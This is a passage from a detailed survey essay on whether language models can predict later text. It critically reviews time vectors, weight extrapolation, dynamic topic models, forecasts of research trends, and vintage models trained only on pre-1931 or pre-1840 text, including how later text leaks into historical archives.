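Even a perfect vector might not help much. The network learned what to do with 20 particular vectors, and a new one may not make it raise the probability of words that were becoming more common. We can predict only that the network will probably treat a vector close to the 2009 token's much like the 2009 token.

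*Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026) moves the embedding of a known biomedical conclusion along a learned direction in which research on that topic has been changing, then has a language model write out the new point as a hypothesis. The system can propose what might come next in a field, but users can't request a conclusion from a specific year, such as 2030, because the distance moved has no fixed relation to calendar time.

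### Periods as differences between weights

A date can also correspond to a change in the whole model. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (Nylund, Gururangan and Smith, 2023), a "time vector" is what remains after subtracting a pretrained model's weights from those of a copy fine-tuned on text from one period:

time vector for 2012 = weights after fine-tuning on 2012 − pretrained weights.

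Adding the vector to the pretrained weights recreates the 2012 model. Averaging, scaling or subtracting vectors before adding them to the weights produces new models without further training. Nylund and colleagues made such vectors from T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Like TLM-1's tokens, vectors for closer periods are more similar. The similarity between two years' vectors is a good guide to how well a model for one year predicts text from the other.

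They first used the vectors to fill gaps. They averaged the vectors from the models for the first and last year of a period, then tested the result on the years in between. The period is 2012 to 2016 for news text and summaries, and 2015 to 2020 for guessing a politician's party from a tweet. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording the model reproduces in the same order.

| T5 model with 3 billion parameters | News text (perplexity) | News summaries (ROUGE-L) | Party affiliation (F1) |
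|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.689 |
| Last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.697 |
| Equal average of the two | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.777 |
| Best mixture for each test year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.794 |
| Fine-tuned on the test year itself | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.834 |

An equal average of the 2012 and 2016 vectors closes over a third of the gap between the last-year model and the target-year model on news text, and over half on party affiliation. The gap on news text is only 0.02 bits per token, so there was little to gain. The best mixtures also give more weight to the nearer year, with more of the 2012 vector for 2013 and more of the 2016 vector for 2015. The same pattern appears for the months between January and December of a single year.

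This is good evidence that intermediate weights correspond to intermediate times, but not evidence about later times. A mixture of the 2012 and 2016 weights contains information from after 2014, including the outcomes of many of that year's stories, whereas a model asked about a year past its cutoff has only text from before that year.

Mixing more years didn't help either. Averaging the vectors of the five years from 2012 to 2016 gave a small T5 a perplexity of 34.70 on news text, slightly worse than the best single-year model (34.45) and far worse than a model trained on all five years together (29.17).

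### The results for later years

Nylund and colleagues also report improvements on later years, but for a different problem. Suppose a developer has labelled examples for a task from 2012 only, and plain text from both 2012 and 2016. The method adds the difference between the two years' language models to the task model:

2016 task vector ≈ α₁ × 2012 task vector + α₂ × 2016 text vector − α₃ × 2012 text vector.

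This improved news summaries and party classification on later years, usually by more when the target year was further from the original one. Bigger models gained more. On party classification, the smallest T5 didn't improve at all, and the middle one got worse on 2016 and 2017 but improved on 2019 and 2020.

The formula includes a model fine-tuned on text from 2016, so it is an easy way to update a task model rather than a prediction of 2016 from earlier text. Nylund and colleagues also tried about 300 combinations of the three multipliers for each target year and reported the best one, which a developer could not have identified without labelled examples from that year. To their surprise, rescaling the 2012 task vector alone improved results on many tasks. Rescaling adds no information about 2016, so some of the reported improvement may have nothing to do with time.

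They also fine-tuned 58 small models, each on a single month of news, and tested them on every month. Models did somewhat better on the same calendar month in other years than on unrelated months. Relative to the average model for the test month, perplexity was 0.04% higher for a model from the same calendar month in another year and 0.77% higher for other mismatched models. The effect is small, but it should continue past any cutoff. A model told that a document is from December could use what it learned from earlier Decembers, even if it has seen no text from that year.

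### Extending the weights without later text

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, ran the stricter experiment, in which a method may use only past models. They updated T5 models on news month by month and estimated a later model by continuing the most recent change:

later weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights).

Setting α = 1 repeats the last month's change in the weights. Setting α = 0 leaves them as they are, which is the persistence baseline. At each step, α was set to the value that would have worked best for the month just past, and the resulting model was tested on the following 12 months. The extrapolated models were consistently worse at predicting news than the latest model.

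A badly chosen α doesn't explain the failure. On news summaries, Madaan and colleagues also selected α using data from the later months. The best value kept changing and was often below 1 or even negative. A negative value means that moving the weights backwards worked better than moving them forwards. A small positive α would resemble the compromise that forecasts best when only some trends continue, but the best α changed sign from month to month, so it can't be chosen in advance.

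They then tried to learn one typical monthly change from the whole series of past models, but this also did worse than the latest model. Averaging past models usually hurt too. The only method that did not make news predictions worse was multiplying all the latest model's weights by a number below 1. Madaan and colleagues think this helps by making the model less confident. If so, it accounts for the greater uncertainty about later years but does not predict what will change. This method did poorly on their other tests, which included classifying papers, satellite images and yearbook photos, and no method consistently beat the latest model across all of them.

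These results are evidence against extrapolating weights, though the models had at most 770 million parameters and weights are hard to extrapolate. Two training runs on the same data can produce quite different weights but nearly the same predictions, so part of the difference between two months' weights is noise. Madaan and colleagues reduced this noise by starting each month's training from the previous month's model. TLM-1's curve might be easier to extend, since it involves one vector per year and the rest of the network stays fixed.

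A more positive result comes from a search system. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* that extending time vectors past the last training period helps their model find the right documents for later questions. But the system searches existing documents that already contain the later facts, so the model only has to rank documents from the right period higher.

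Madaan and colleagues conclude that researchers should state explicit assumptions about how the data changes rather than look for better ways of extending weights. Without such assumptions, later text could differ from past text in any way, and a method that does well on one possible future would do badly on another.

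## Can a model learn a trend in language and carry it forward?

Madaan and colleagues call for explicit assumptions about how data changes. Researchers had been building such assumptions into models of text since at least 2006, by letting topics or word meanings drift from year to year and testing the models on the next year's text.

### Topics and meanings that drift

A topic model treats a document as a mixture of topics, each of which is a set of probabilities for words. Blei and Lafferty (2006), in *Dynamic Topic Models*, let these probabilities change over time. Every word has a score in every topic, and the score moves by a random step each year:

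score this year = score last year + random step.

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Blei and Lafferty applied their dynamic topic model to the journal *Science*, using 20 topics and 250 articles from each year between 1881 and 1999. At five-year intervals through the twentieth century, they predicted the following year's articles from all the earlier ones. The dynamic model always did better than static models fitted to either all the earlier years or the latest year alone.

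The dynamic model's scores follow a random walk, so its best forecast for next year is its estimate of this year, not a continuation of the trend. Its advantage probably comes from estimating the recent past more accurately. One year of the collection contains only about 62,500 words, which is very little for fitting 20 topics over a vocabulary of nearly 16,000. The dynamic model also uses earlier years, giving older ones less weight. For a word whose share grew from 1% to 2% to 4%, as in the earlier example, it would predict 4% or a little less.

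Bamler and Mandt (2017), in *Dynamic Word Embeddings*, made nearly the same assumption about vectors that represent word meanings. They used the previous period's vectors to predict which words would occur together in each period. Their drifting vectors did better than vectors trained separately on each period. The advantage was larger on two small collections, the US presidents' State of the Union addresses and a set of news tweets, than on Google Books, which had about ten billion words. We would expect this pattern if the method mainly removes noise from the estimate of the recent past.

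Blei and Lafferty suggested adding a drift term to capture the rise and fall of topics and terms. Glynn, Tokdar and colleagues (2015) did something similar in *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Linear Topic Models*. They added polynomial trends and repeating cycles to the shares of topics, and report that this improved predictions of how common topics would be at later dates. This supports trend extrapolation, but only for the shares of whole topics, which are much easier to predict than text. Tests of this kind seem to have been uncommon. *Neural Dynamic Focused Topic Model* (2023), which scores predictions several steps ahead, reports finding no explicit statement of this measure in earlier work on dynamic topic models.

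### A forecast for every word

*Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) is the most direct attempt to build a trend into a modern language model. The task is to give high probability to a year's documents, given the documents from all earlier years. The documents are abstracts of natural language processing (NLP) papers. Li and Flanigan trained on 37,816 abstracts from 2003 to 2019, chose settings using 5,919 from 2020, and tested on 5,529 from 2021. The underlying model is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so its original training data can't include text from 2020 or 2021.

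The simplest version adjusts GPT-2's predictions using the recent history of each word. For 2021, it works as follows:

1. Count how often each word appears in the abstracts of each of the last few years, up to 2020, and take the logarithms of the frequencies.
2. Feed a word's yearly numbers in order to an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a vector summarizing what it has read. The same LSTM handles every word.
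3. Multiply the final vector by a learned one to get a single number, the word's bias for 2021.
4. Add the bias to the score GPT-2 gives the word as the next one in the text, then apply the softmax.

The probability of the word w is then

p(w | text so far, earlier years) = exp(E_w · H + B_w) ÷ Σᵥ exp(E_v · H + B_v),

where H is GPT-2's vector for the text so far, E_w is its vector for the word, B_w is the forecast bias, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. The published formula leaves out the exponentials, without which the results would not be valid probabilities. A bias of 0.74 would raise a word from 4% to 8% if the other scores stayed the same, while a negative bias would lower it.

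When the system trains on abstracts from 2015, the LSTM's input stops at 2014, so it learns from many examples how a word's history relates to its use in the following year. The time-aware models in earlier sections, including date-prefixed models and TLM-1, are not trained to do this. Someone would have to extend TLM-1's curve of year tokens by hand to cover later years.

However, without the bias, GPT-2 would learn an average over all the training years. Much of the bias may therefore simply move predictions from that average to the recent past, which a model needs to do even if it only repeats last year's language.

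### Why the forecast needs a gate

Word counts don't capture what researchers write about a topic. If many abstracts in 2019 report that pretraining led to large improvements, a reader would expect more papers about pretraining, even before the word's frequency rises. Li and Flanigan's second version is meant to use this information. For each year, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a masked-word model released in 2019, on that year's abstracts. They averaged its vectors for all occurrences of each word and fed these yearly averages to the LSTM in place of the counts.

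On its own, this made predictions worse than plain GPT-2's. Li and Flanigan think the forecast contained good words to use but no information about when to use them. A word's bias is the same at every position in every abstract, so a bias of 0.74 that raises the word's probability from 4% to 8% in one place raises it from 50% to 68% in another, where GPT-2 already rates it likely. One generated abstract starts as an overview of information extraction, then lists multi-document summarization as a special focus.

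The third version therefore adds a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the text so far:

bias for w at this position = α × σ(H · C · b_w) × (E_w · D · b_w).

Here b_w is the word's forecast, now a vector instead of a single number. C and D are learned matrices, α sets the overall strength, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor with σ is the gate. When it is near 0, GPT-2 continues the text as usual, and when it is near 1, the forecast has its full effect.

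### The trend against last year's words

Li and Flanigan report perplexity over all words and over "content words", which exclude 1,372 common words that give little information about a paper's ideas. Their results for both later years are below.

| Model | 2020, all words | 2020, content words | 2021, all words | 2021, content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all training years | 19.97 | 82.59 | 22.76 | 102.03 |
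| GPT-2, latest two years | 21.66 | 91.36 | 21.53 | 94.37 |
| GPT-2, latest three years | 21.08 | 88.75 | 21.06 | 92.06 |
| Last year's frequencies | 19.97 | 83.18 | 21.23 | 88.38 |
| Forecast from frequencies | 19.97 | 82.43 | 20.20 | 87.68 |
| Forecast from embeddings, no gate | 23.47 | 96.64 | 23.21 | 102.11 |
| Forecast from embeddings, with gate | 19.66 | 77.54 | 19.81 | 82.43 |

On the 2021 abstracts, the gated model's perplexity is 13% lower than that of GPT-2 trained on all years, and 19% lower on content words. But a model could beat this GPT-2 without extrapolating, because GPT-2's predictions average over 17 years of changing vocabulary. Its training text also ends in 2019, while the biases for 2021 use data from 2020, so some of the gap may reflect the extra year of data. On the 2020 abstracts, the frequency forecast and the all-years model have the same perplexity over all words,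 and neither had an extra year of data.

A better test compares the frequency forecast with the model that uses last year's frequencies directly, without the LSTM. That model is close to a persistence baseline, and both models have counts up to the year before the test. On content words, forecasting lowers perplexity from 88.38 to 87.68 in 2021, a drop of 0.8%, or about 0.01 bits per word. The drop in 2020 is similar, at 0.9%. So the trend in a word's frequency helps slightly in predicting the words that convey what a paper is about.

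Over all words, forecasting improves the score by 4.9% in 2021, so it must have helped more with the common words. The forecast may have captured a change in how researchers write abstracts more than a change in what they study. But there is no such gain in 2020, when both models score 19.97, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

The LSTM may forecast well despite its small gain, since even the best possible forecast may beat persistence by only a little. The skill score can't be calculated because Li and Flanigan didn't train a model on other abstracts from 2021.

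The gated model gives stronger evidence. In 2021, its perplexity on content words is 6.7% lower than with the previous year's frequencies, or about 0.10 bits per word. In 2020, it is 6.8% lower. Li and Flanigan chose their settings on 2020 data, which slightly inflates the improvement for that year but not for 2021.

The gated model differs from the persistence baseline in three ways: it uses several years of history, it uses embeddings instead of counts, and it has a gate. Only the history clearly involves a trend. The gate alone could help a model use last year's vocabulary in the right places, and the poor result without it suggests that the gate matters a lot. Li and Flanigan did not test a gated model that used only last year's frequencies, which would have been an informative comparison.

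A single test year is also limited evidence. When tested on 2020, GPT-2 did better if trained on all the years than on only the latest two or three, but the reverse was true for 2021. Li and Flanigan report p-values below 0.001 for the improvements over the baseline, but those values reflect the number of abstracts. All the abstracts in a test set share the same year's fashions, so the p-values don't show whether the improvements would hold in other years.

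### What the generated abstracts look like

To test generation, Li and Flanigan had each model generate 100 abstracts and compared each abstract's content words with those of the most similar real abstract. For 2021, the gated model scores 20.12 on their overlap measure, where higher is better, compared with 16.22 for GPT-2 trained on all years and 19.69 for GPT-2 trained on only the latest two years. Training GPT-2 only on recent years therefore achieves most of the improvement in generated text without modeling a trend.

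They also asked NLP doctoral students to judge whether each abstract's topic, problem and method were clear, correct and new. The students didn't know which model had written which abstract.

| Model | New topic | New problem | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all training years | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-2, latest two years | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-2, latest three years | 0% | 17% | 12% |
| Forecast from frequencies | 17% | 0% | 25% |
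| Forecast from embeddings, with gate | 33% | 17% | 50% |

The gated model does best or ties for best in every column, and it scored 100% for clear and correct topics, problems and methods. But raters counted an idea as new if they had never seen it or if it matched recent research, so a model could score well for novelty by repeating recent ideas. The GPT-2 trained on the two latest years still scored almost nothing for novelty, although its abstracts should resemble recent research more than those of a model trained on all years. That makes me doubt that the ratings measure what they are supposed to.

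The ratings may also rest on very few abstracts. Li and Flanigan state that they evaluated 100 per model, but for three of the five models, every score is a rounded multiple of one twelfth, which would be very unlikely with 100 abstracts each. If the real number was 12, the gated model's lead on new topics is four abstracts against one. They give no measure of agreement between raters, and they did not have the model with last year's frequencies rated.

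Li and Flanigan acknowledge that their models can't generate completely new topics, problems or methods. The forecast can only raise or lower the probability of words that already have a history. The samples they published also don't much resemble abstracts from 2021. One from the gated model proposes finding relations between named entities with a clustering algorithm that uses word embeddings. Li and Flanigan describe such content as closer to recent research, but it could have appeared at a conference in 2015, before the word "pretrain" began the sharp rise that they measured from 2018.

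### Simple trends in more recent text

Simpler methods than an LSTM can also forecast word use over short periods. *Beyond Via* (2026) fits a straight line to the yearly frequency of individual words in scientific papers up to 2021, and these lines predict frequencies in the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. The paper then extends the lines past the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and treats any departure from them as a sign that researchers were writing with language models. This assumes that the trends would otherwise have continued. The departures also show a limit of such forecasts, since data up to 2021 could not reveal which words chatbots would make popular.

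In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether trends can predict what researchers will study. They sorted about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 into 202 topics and predicted how much each topic's share would change between the first year and the second. Extending a straight line through the monthly counts gave an R² of 0.15, meaning the forecast accounted for 15% of the variation in the actual changes. For pairs of topics appearing in the same paper, the R² was 0.19.

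A forecast that repeats a topic's average share from the first year can't score above zero on this measure, so the trend does beat that forecast. But the forecast is a weak baseline, because if a topic grows steadily, its share at the end of the first year is already halfway between the two yearly averages. Repeating the last month's share would then capture half the change without any extrapolation. Ajith and colleagues don't report a last-month baseline.

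Their other results illustrate how hard it is to predict the size of a change. Forecasts based on how often a topic's papers had been cited correlate better with the actual changes (0.61) than the straight line does (0.52), yet the forecasts have an R² of −2.37. They rank the topics fairly well but greatly misjudge how much each will move. A language model with the same fault would raise the probabilities of the right words by the wrong amount, and its log loss could be worse than under persistence.

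### Larger models

Li and Flanigan's GPT-2 uses 768-entry vectors, like the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. They note that their method is hard to apply to large models such as GPT-4, because it changes the architecture and requires fine-tuning, and they suggest developing prompts for the task instead. The 2026 studies of larger models mostly use prompts, so they show how well these models predict the content of later papers, but not whether a forecast bias would still improve predictions at a larger scale.

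In one of Ajith and colleagues' tests, a model receives the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that most influenced a later paper, and has to write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 then grades how similar the model's version is to the real one, from 1 to 10.

| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same field | 1.27 |
| A copy of one of the influential papers | 4.31 |
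| Qwen 3 8B, fine-tuned | 3.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 4.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 with access to all the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

Copying an influential paper is a kind of persistence baseline, and both of the smaller models score below it. GPT-5 closes about 23% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, or 27% with access to the literature. Leakage doesn't seem to explain the better results, because GPT-5.2 and two Claude models, all with cutoffs after the start of the test period, score no higher than GPT-5. So larger models do more than repeat existing text here, at least when they have the right starting materials.

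But those materials contain information from the future, because the list of influential works shows which lines of research somebody later combined. In one example, the real paper from September 2025 detects unanswerable questions by finding a direction in a language model's internal activations. Its list included one study of how models represent unanswerable questions internally and another on linear structure in their representations of truth. GPT-5 with access to the literature combined the two in an abstract titled "Answerability Directions" and scored 9 out of 10. Combining them was a good inference, but much easier than predicting in 2024 that anyone would write such a paper.

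*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model only earlier papers and has it propose five research ideas for each of 52 machine-learning topics at each of 12 monthly cutoffs. GPT-4.1-mini then checks whether papers from roughly the next four months match those ideas. GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 75.6% of cases when given a short summary of recent papers, and in 48.7% when given up to 20 recent abstracts. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 94.9% with the summary.

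The small model was probably not better at forecasting. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how general each idea was, from 0 to 12, without showing it any later papers. Ideas from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6.58 and those from GPT-4.1 averaged 3.58, and the most general ideas were matched about twice as often as the most specific. They don't know how much of the difference in the models' forecasting scores comes from generality. They also warn that an idea can match because it continues existing work. No baseline submitted the previous month's papers as forecasts, so repeating recent work might have scored well.

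One of their methods does describe trends, by giving the model research directions ranked by recent activity. With GPT-4.1, this method produced at least one match in 62.5% of cases, which was better than giving the model recent abstracts but worse than giving it the summary. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this method often produced fewer than five ideas. Still, there is no sign that describing the trend helped more than a good account of current work.

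### Longer horizons

None of these tests involves forecasting more than about a year ahead. To forecast 2023 from the end of 2021, Li and Flanigan's method would need word frequencies for 2022, which wouldn't exist yet. A user could substitute the model's own forecast for 2022, but any error in it would then be part of the input for the 2023 forecast.

A prompt can ask directly for text from a future date, skipping the intermediate years. *Time-R1* (2025) asks a model for three news headlines and abstracts written as if on a chosen future day. The prompt asks for trend extrapolation by telling the model to infer what stage of development a subject might have reached by then. It also tells the model to avoid extreme or highly unlikely scenarios. That is reasonable for one plausible article, but real news regularly includes events that seemed very unlikely a year earlier. A thousand articles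 that followed the instruction would contain too few surprises, so probabilities estimated from them would be badly calibrated.

Ajith and colleagues tried the step-by-step approach on a simulated period of 12 months. Their system started with the literature as of 1 October 2024 and simulated one day at a time. It picked teams of authors and the earlier papers they would build on, had GPT-5 write the titles and abstracts, and added the new papers to the literature that later ones could draw on. They ran the simulation six times.

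The simulated papers were consistently less diverse than the real papers of the same months. They also became less novel over the year when compared with all earlier papers, including simulated ones. Their novelty hardly declined when they were compared only with real papers from before the simulation began. The simulated papers were therefore becoming more like each other, rather than drifting back towards old research. The simulated choice of authors and sources was more varied than in reality, so the lack of diversity seems to arise when GPT-5 writes the abstracts.

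## What do models trained only on historical text expect of later decades?

If a language model's training text ends in 1930, researchers can compare its expectations with more than ninety years of known events. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sees this as one use for the vintage model he helped build, according to Highload's *Вінтажний чат-бот*. A vintage model is trained only on historical text. The forecasts of research papers in the previous section reach about a year ahead, and point-in-time models with cutoffs in the 2010s can be compared with little more than a decade of later events.

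Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930 would not work as well as training one only on older text. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gave current models forecasting questions from before their training cutoffs and told them to ignore any information they had about the outcomes. It measured their forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on these questions but 0.24 on questions from after their cutoffs, whose outcomes could not have been in their training data. Early forecasts by people on the website Metaculus scored 0.232 on the first set and 0.243 on the second, so the two sets were about equally hard. The models evidently used information they had been told to ignore.

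In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they know of. They trained talkie on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931, because US copyright has expired on works from that period. The training text for TypewriterLM, from *A Language Model from 1913*, ends just before the First World War. Ranke-4B, by a team of economic historians, comes in several versions with different cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* trains small models on Polish text, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) uses Chinese text from before the First Opium War.

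| Model | Parameters | Tokens of training text | Intended cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946, by version |
| Wieszcz-XIX, largest model | 349 million | 6.7 billion | 1918 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.24 billion | 1840 |

### How surprising are later events?

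Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured talkie's loss on them in bits per byte. The average loss for each decade rises after 1930, most clearly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. They call this an early attempt to study how a vintage model anticipates the future. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text, but their chart of the events shows only talkie.

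*A Language Model from 1913* compares vintage models with a modern one, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines of each century. The vintage models' loss starts to rise around their training cutoffs and stays higher afterwards. Llama's loss stays almost flat and falls slightly for recent events. So descriptions of recent events are not harder to predict in general, and the rise must come from the vintage models' training data.

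As with newer models, a rise alone doesn't show a failure to extrapolate. The TypewriterLM test can't show whether the model can extrapolate either, because each prompt has a question about the model's opinion of an event, then a description of the event, and then the year. The model therefore has to predict the description without knowing the date.

A better test would measure TypewriterLM's loss on a description of a 1960 event twice, once with "1960" placed before the text and once with "1913". If the loss were lower with "1960", the model would be predicting different things for 1960 than for its own time. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

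### Why does talkie's curve level off?

The plateau more likely reflects the limits of what talkie learned from its training text than a lack of change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Many of the people who held power in 1940 were already in the newspapers in 1930, but very few of those who held power in 1970 were. Once none of the names appear in a model's training text, its loss should be about the same on a description from 1975 as on one from 1995. Even the best possible predictor's loss would level off for the same reason.

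New words could produce the same curve. *Wieszcz-XIX* compares 14 terms from after 1918 with 14 older ones, each in a sentence written in the style of the period. Its largest model takes 3.1 more bits per byte to predict the newer terms than the older ones, while two modern Polish models take slightly fewer. The figure for each term depends heavily on whether its individual words are new. The Polish for "Second World War" takes only 0.73 bits per byte, because every word in it was ordinary in 1900, while "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, takes 8.17.

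This is a serious problem for treating surprise as a forecast. A model whose forecasts ruled out a second world war could still have a low loss on a plain description of one, and a high loss on a minor news item about penicillin. Talkie's curve may therefore mostly reflect the share of new words and names in the descriptions, in which case it would level off when that share stopped growing.

Modern phrasing is a less convincing explanation, because the newspaper's staff presumably described the events of 1880 in modern English too, which would raise the loss in every decade. Phrasing does affect vintage models, though. When *A Language Model from 1913* rewrote questions about everyday activities in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Talkie's rose from 51.2% to 52.3%, which is not a statistically significant change, so Talkie may be less sensitive to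 phrasing.

The choice of events also affects the loss. Editors pick events that look important in hindsight, and the subjects they pick differ between decades. If the 1960s list contains more space flights and the 1880s list more elections, part of the difference in loss comes from the subjects.

Some text from after Talkie's cutoff also leaked into its training data. When asked who was US president in 1936, it names Franklin Roosevelt and lists New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues report that it also gives some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaked text lowers the loss on events of the 1930s and 1940s, which could be why the rise is clearest in the 1950s. But a model without leaks might show the same delay, because the world of 1935 still resembled that of 1930.

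Ranke-4B could help separate these explanations. If researchers scored the same descriptions with versions whose training text ends in 1913 and 1946, phrasing and the choice of events would affect both versions. A rise that moved with the cutoff would have to come from the training text, as it did for the *DatedGPT* models.

### How later text gets into old archives

Leaks are hard to prevent in historical collections because documents often contain text written after their listed date. A 1925 novel may have an introduction from 1960, and a catalog may list a modern book under the wrong year. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. Better transcription can add to the problem, since they found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts.

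*A Language Model from 1913* traces two of TypewriterLM's leaks to the way libraries date journals. A catalog may give every volume the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be counted as text from before 1914. TypewriterLM learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from volumes like these.

The raw Polish collection, supposedly all from 1918 or earlier, contained the word "Hitler" in 331 documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, for leaks, duplication and other faults. Between 0.04% and 0.38% of the remaining text is still from later, mainly translations that a library had filed under the original author's period.

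Liu's first attempt went wrong because old Chinese books often carry no date. The software assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, and it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu then gave the model a list of the names of Qing emperors' reigns, up to the one current in 1840. The model ranked the first character of the next reign's name as the most likely continuation, which suggested that later text had entered its training data, because that name was not in use until 1851. After Liu dated the books again and retrained the model, it continued the list with the names of earlier reigns.

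Tests of what a model can recall may miss leaks of later text into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* asked the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930. Talkie almost never gave both the right year and correct further information, and it gave correct further information, with or without the right year, in 0.9% of cases. But for events before 1931, which it should know, the rates were only 34.5% and 53.3%. A model that fails to recall most of what its developers meant to teach it will also fail to recall most of what leaked, so the near-zero score is consistent with talkie's knowledge of the New Deal.

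### Dividing by a modern model's surprise

Liu avoided several problems with lists of famous events by using the annals of the Qing dynasty as the test text. Historians compiled the annals between 1914 and 1927. They cover 1645 to 1911 year by year, so they describe events before and after the 1840 cutoff in much the same style. One historian drafted all the chapters for 1736 to 1874.

Some years could still be harder to predict, for example because their entries contain more rare names. Liu corrects for this by dividing the vintage model's loss by a modern model's loss on the same text:

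relative surprise = bits per character of Lüshi-1840 ÷ bits per character of the modern model.

Suppose Lüshi-1840 and the modern model both need 3 bits per character for a quiet year and 4 for a year full of names. Both losses rise by a third, but the ratio of Lüshi-1840's loss to the modern model's stays at 1. If Lüshi-1840 needs 5 bits for a later year on which the modern model still needs 4, the ratio rises to 1.25. The ratio removes the effect of difficulty only if hard text raises both losses by roughly the same percentage.

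With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the modern model, the ratio rises by 38% (95% confidence interval 33% to 44%), from 0.958 for events up to 1820 to 1.326 for events after 1840. The result is almost the same when Liu divides by the losses of four other modern models instead. The ratio of one modern model's loss to another's changes by less than 1% between the two periods.

The division removes only the difficulty that both models share. Qwen2.5-7B presumably learned about the events of the 1850s from its training text, which nobody in 1840 could have done. So the 38% partly reflects information that no extrapolation could have supplied, and we can't use it to measure how far Lüshi-1840 falls short of the best possible forecast.

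The increase is also not a sudden jump at 1840.

| Years described | Relative surprise |
|---|---|
| 1770s | 0.88 |
| 1790s | 0.95 |
| 1820s | 1.04 |
| 1830s | 1.10 |
| 1840s | 1.20 |
| 1850s | 1.31 |
| Last years of the dynasty | 1.45 |

The ratio passes 1 two decades before the intended cutoff because the Qing court compiled the chronicle of each reign after the reign ended. It compiled the chronicle for 1821 to 1850 in 1856, so a collection of books written before 1840 has no court chronicle for any year after 1820. Liu checked this by measuring the share of six-character sequences in the annals that also appear in the training text. The share is 17% for years up to 1820, 13% for the 1820s, 10% for the 1830s and 2% to 4% after the 1840s.

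Liu then trained two smaller models, each with 294 million parameters. One was trained on the same text as Lüshi-1840, and the other also on the later court records and some other late books, which made the collection 2.7% larger. Their losses differ by at most 2% in every decade up to the 1810s. From the 1820s, when the added court records begin, the model trained without them does worse. Adding the later text roughly halved the increase in relative surprise, from 33% to 16%.

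The same probably happens in other collections, because people write much of the text about any given year after that year has ended. Most histories of 1929 appeared after 1930, so talkie can't have learned from them. This may be why the losses of the vintage models in *A Language Model from 1913* start to rise shortly before their cutoffs. It would also fit Highload's report that talkie describes the Nazis as an antisemitic party but names their leader as Hermann Josef von Hitler, born in 1870. The most recent period that a vintage model has learned well may therefore be some years before its cutoff.

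A third small model was trained without any books labelled as Qing. Its loss on events after 1840 is 17% higher than that of the model trained on text up to 1840, although neither was trained on later text. Liu attributes the difference to the 1840 model's familiarity with the official prose of the period. The persistence baseline relies on the same continuity between recent and later text. The model without Qing books also had less training text, which may account for some of the difference.

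### Do larger vintage models look further ahead?

Levine and colleagues want to measure how a vintage model's forecasts improve with its size and get worse over longer horizons, but nobody seems to have published results on this yet. They planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but it had apparently not appeared by September. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a GPT-3.5-level model.

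In the smaller projects, larger size seems to help with the training period more than with what follows, as in Li and colleagues' web-page benchmark. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, increasing the parameters from 107 million to 349 million lowered the loss on unseen text of the period from 1.249 to 1.149 bits per byte, but the extra loss on terms from after 1918 hardly changed (3.13 to 3.06). Liu's main model, with 983 million parameters, has a somewhat larger increase in relative surprise after 1840 than the 294-million-parameter model trained on the same books (38% against 33%). These models are tiny, and none of the tests involves forecasting, so a GPT-3-level model could still behave differently.

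Size is also a poor guide to ability when the training text is bad. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raises this to 70%. For this reason, Talkie is probably weaker than a modern model with 13 billion parameters. On average, it does worse than its modern counterpart even on questions that require no knowledge of later events.

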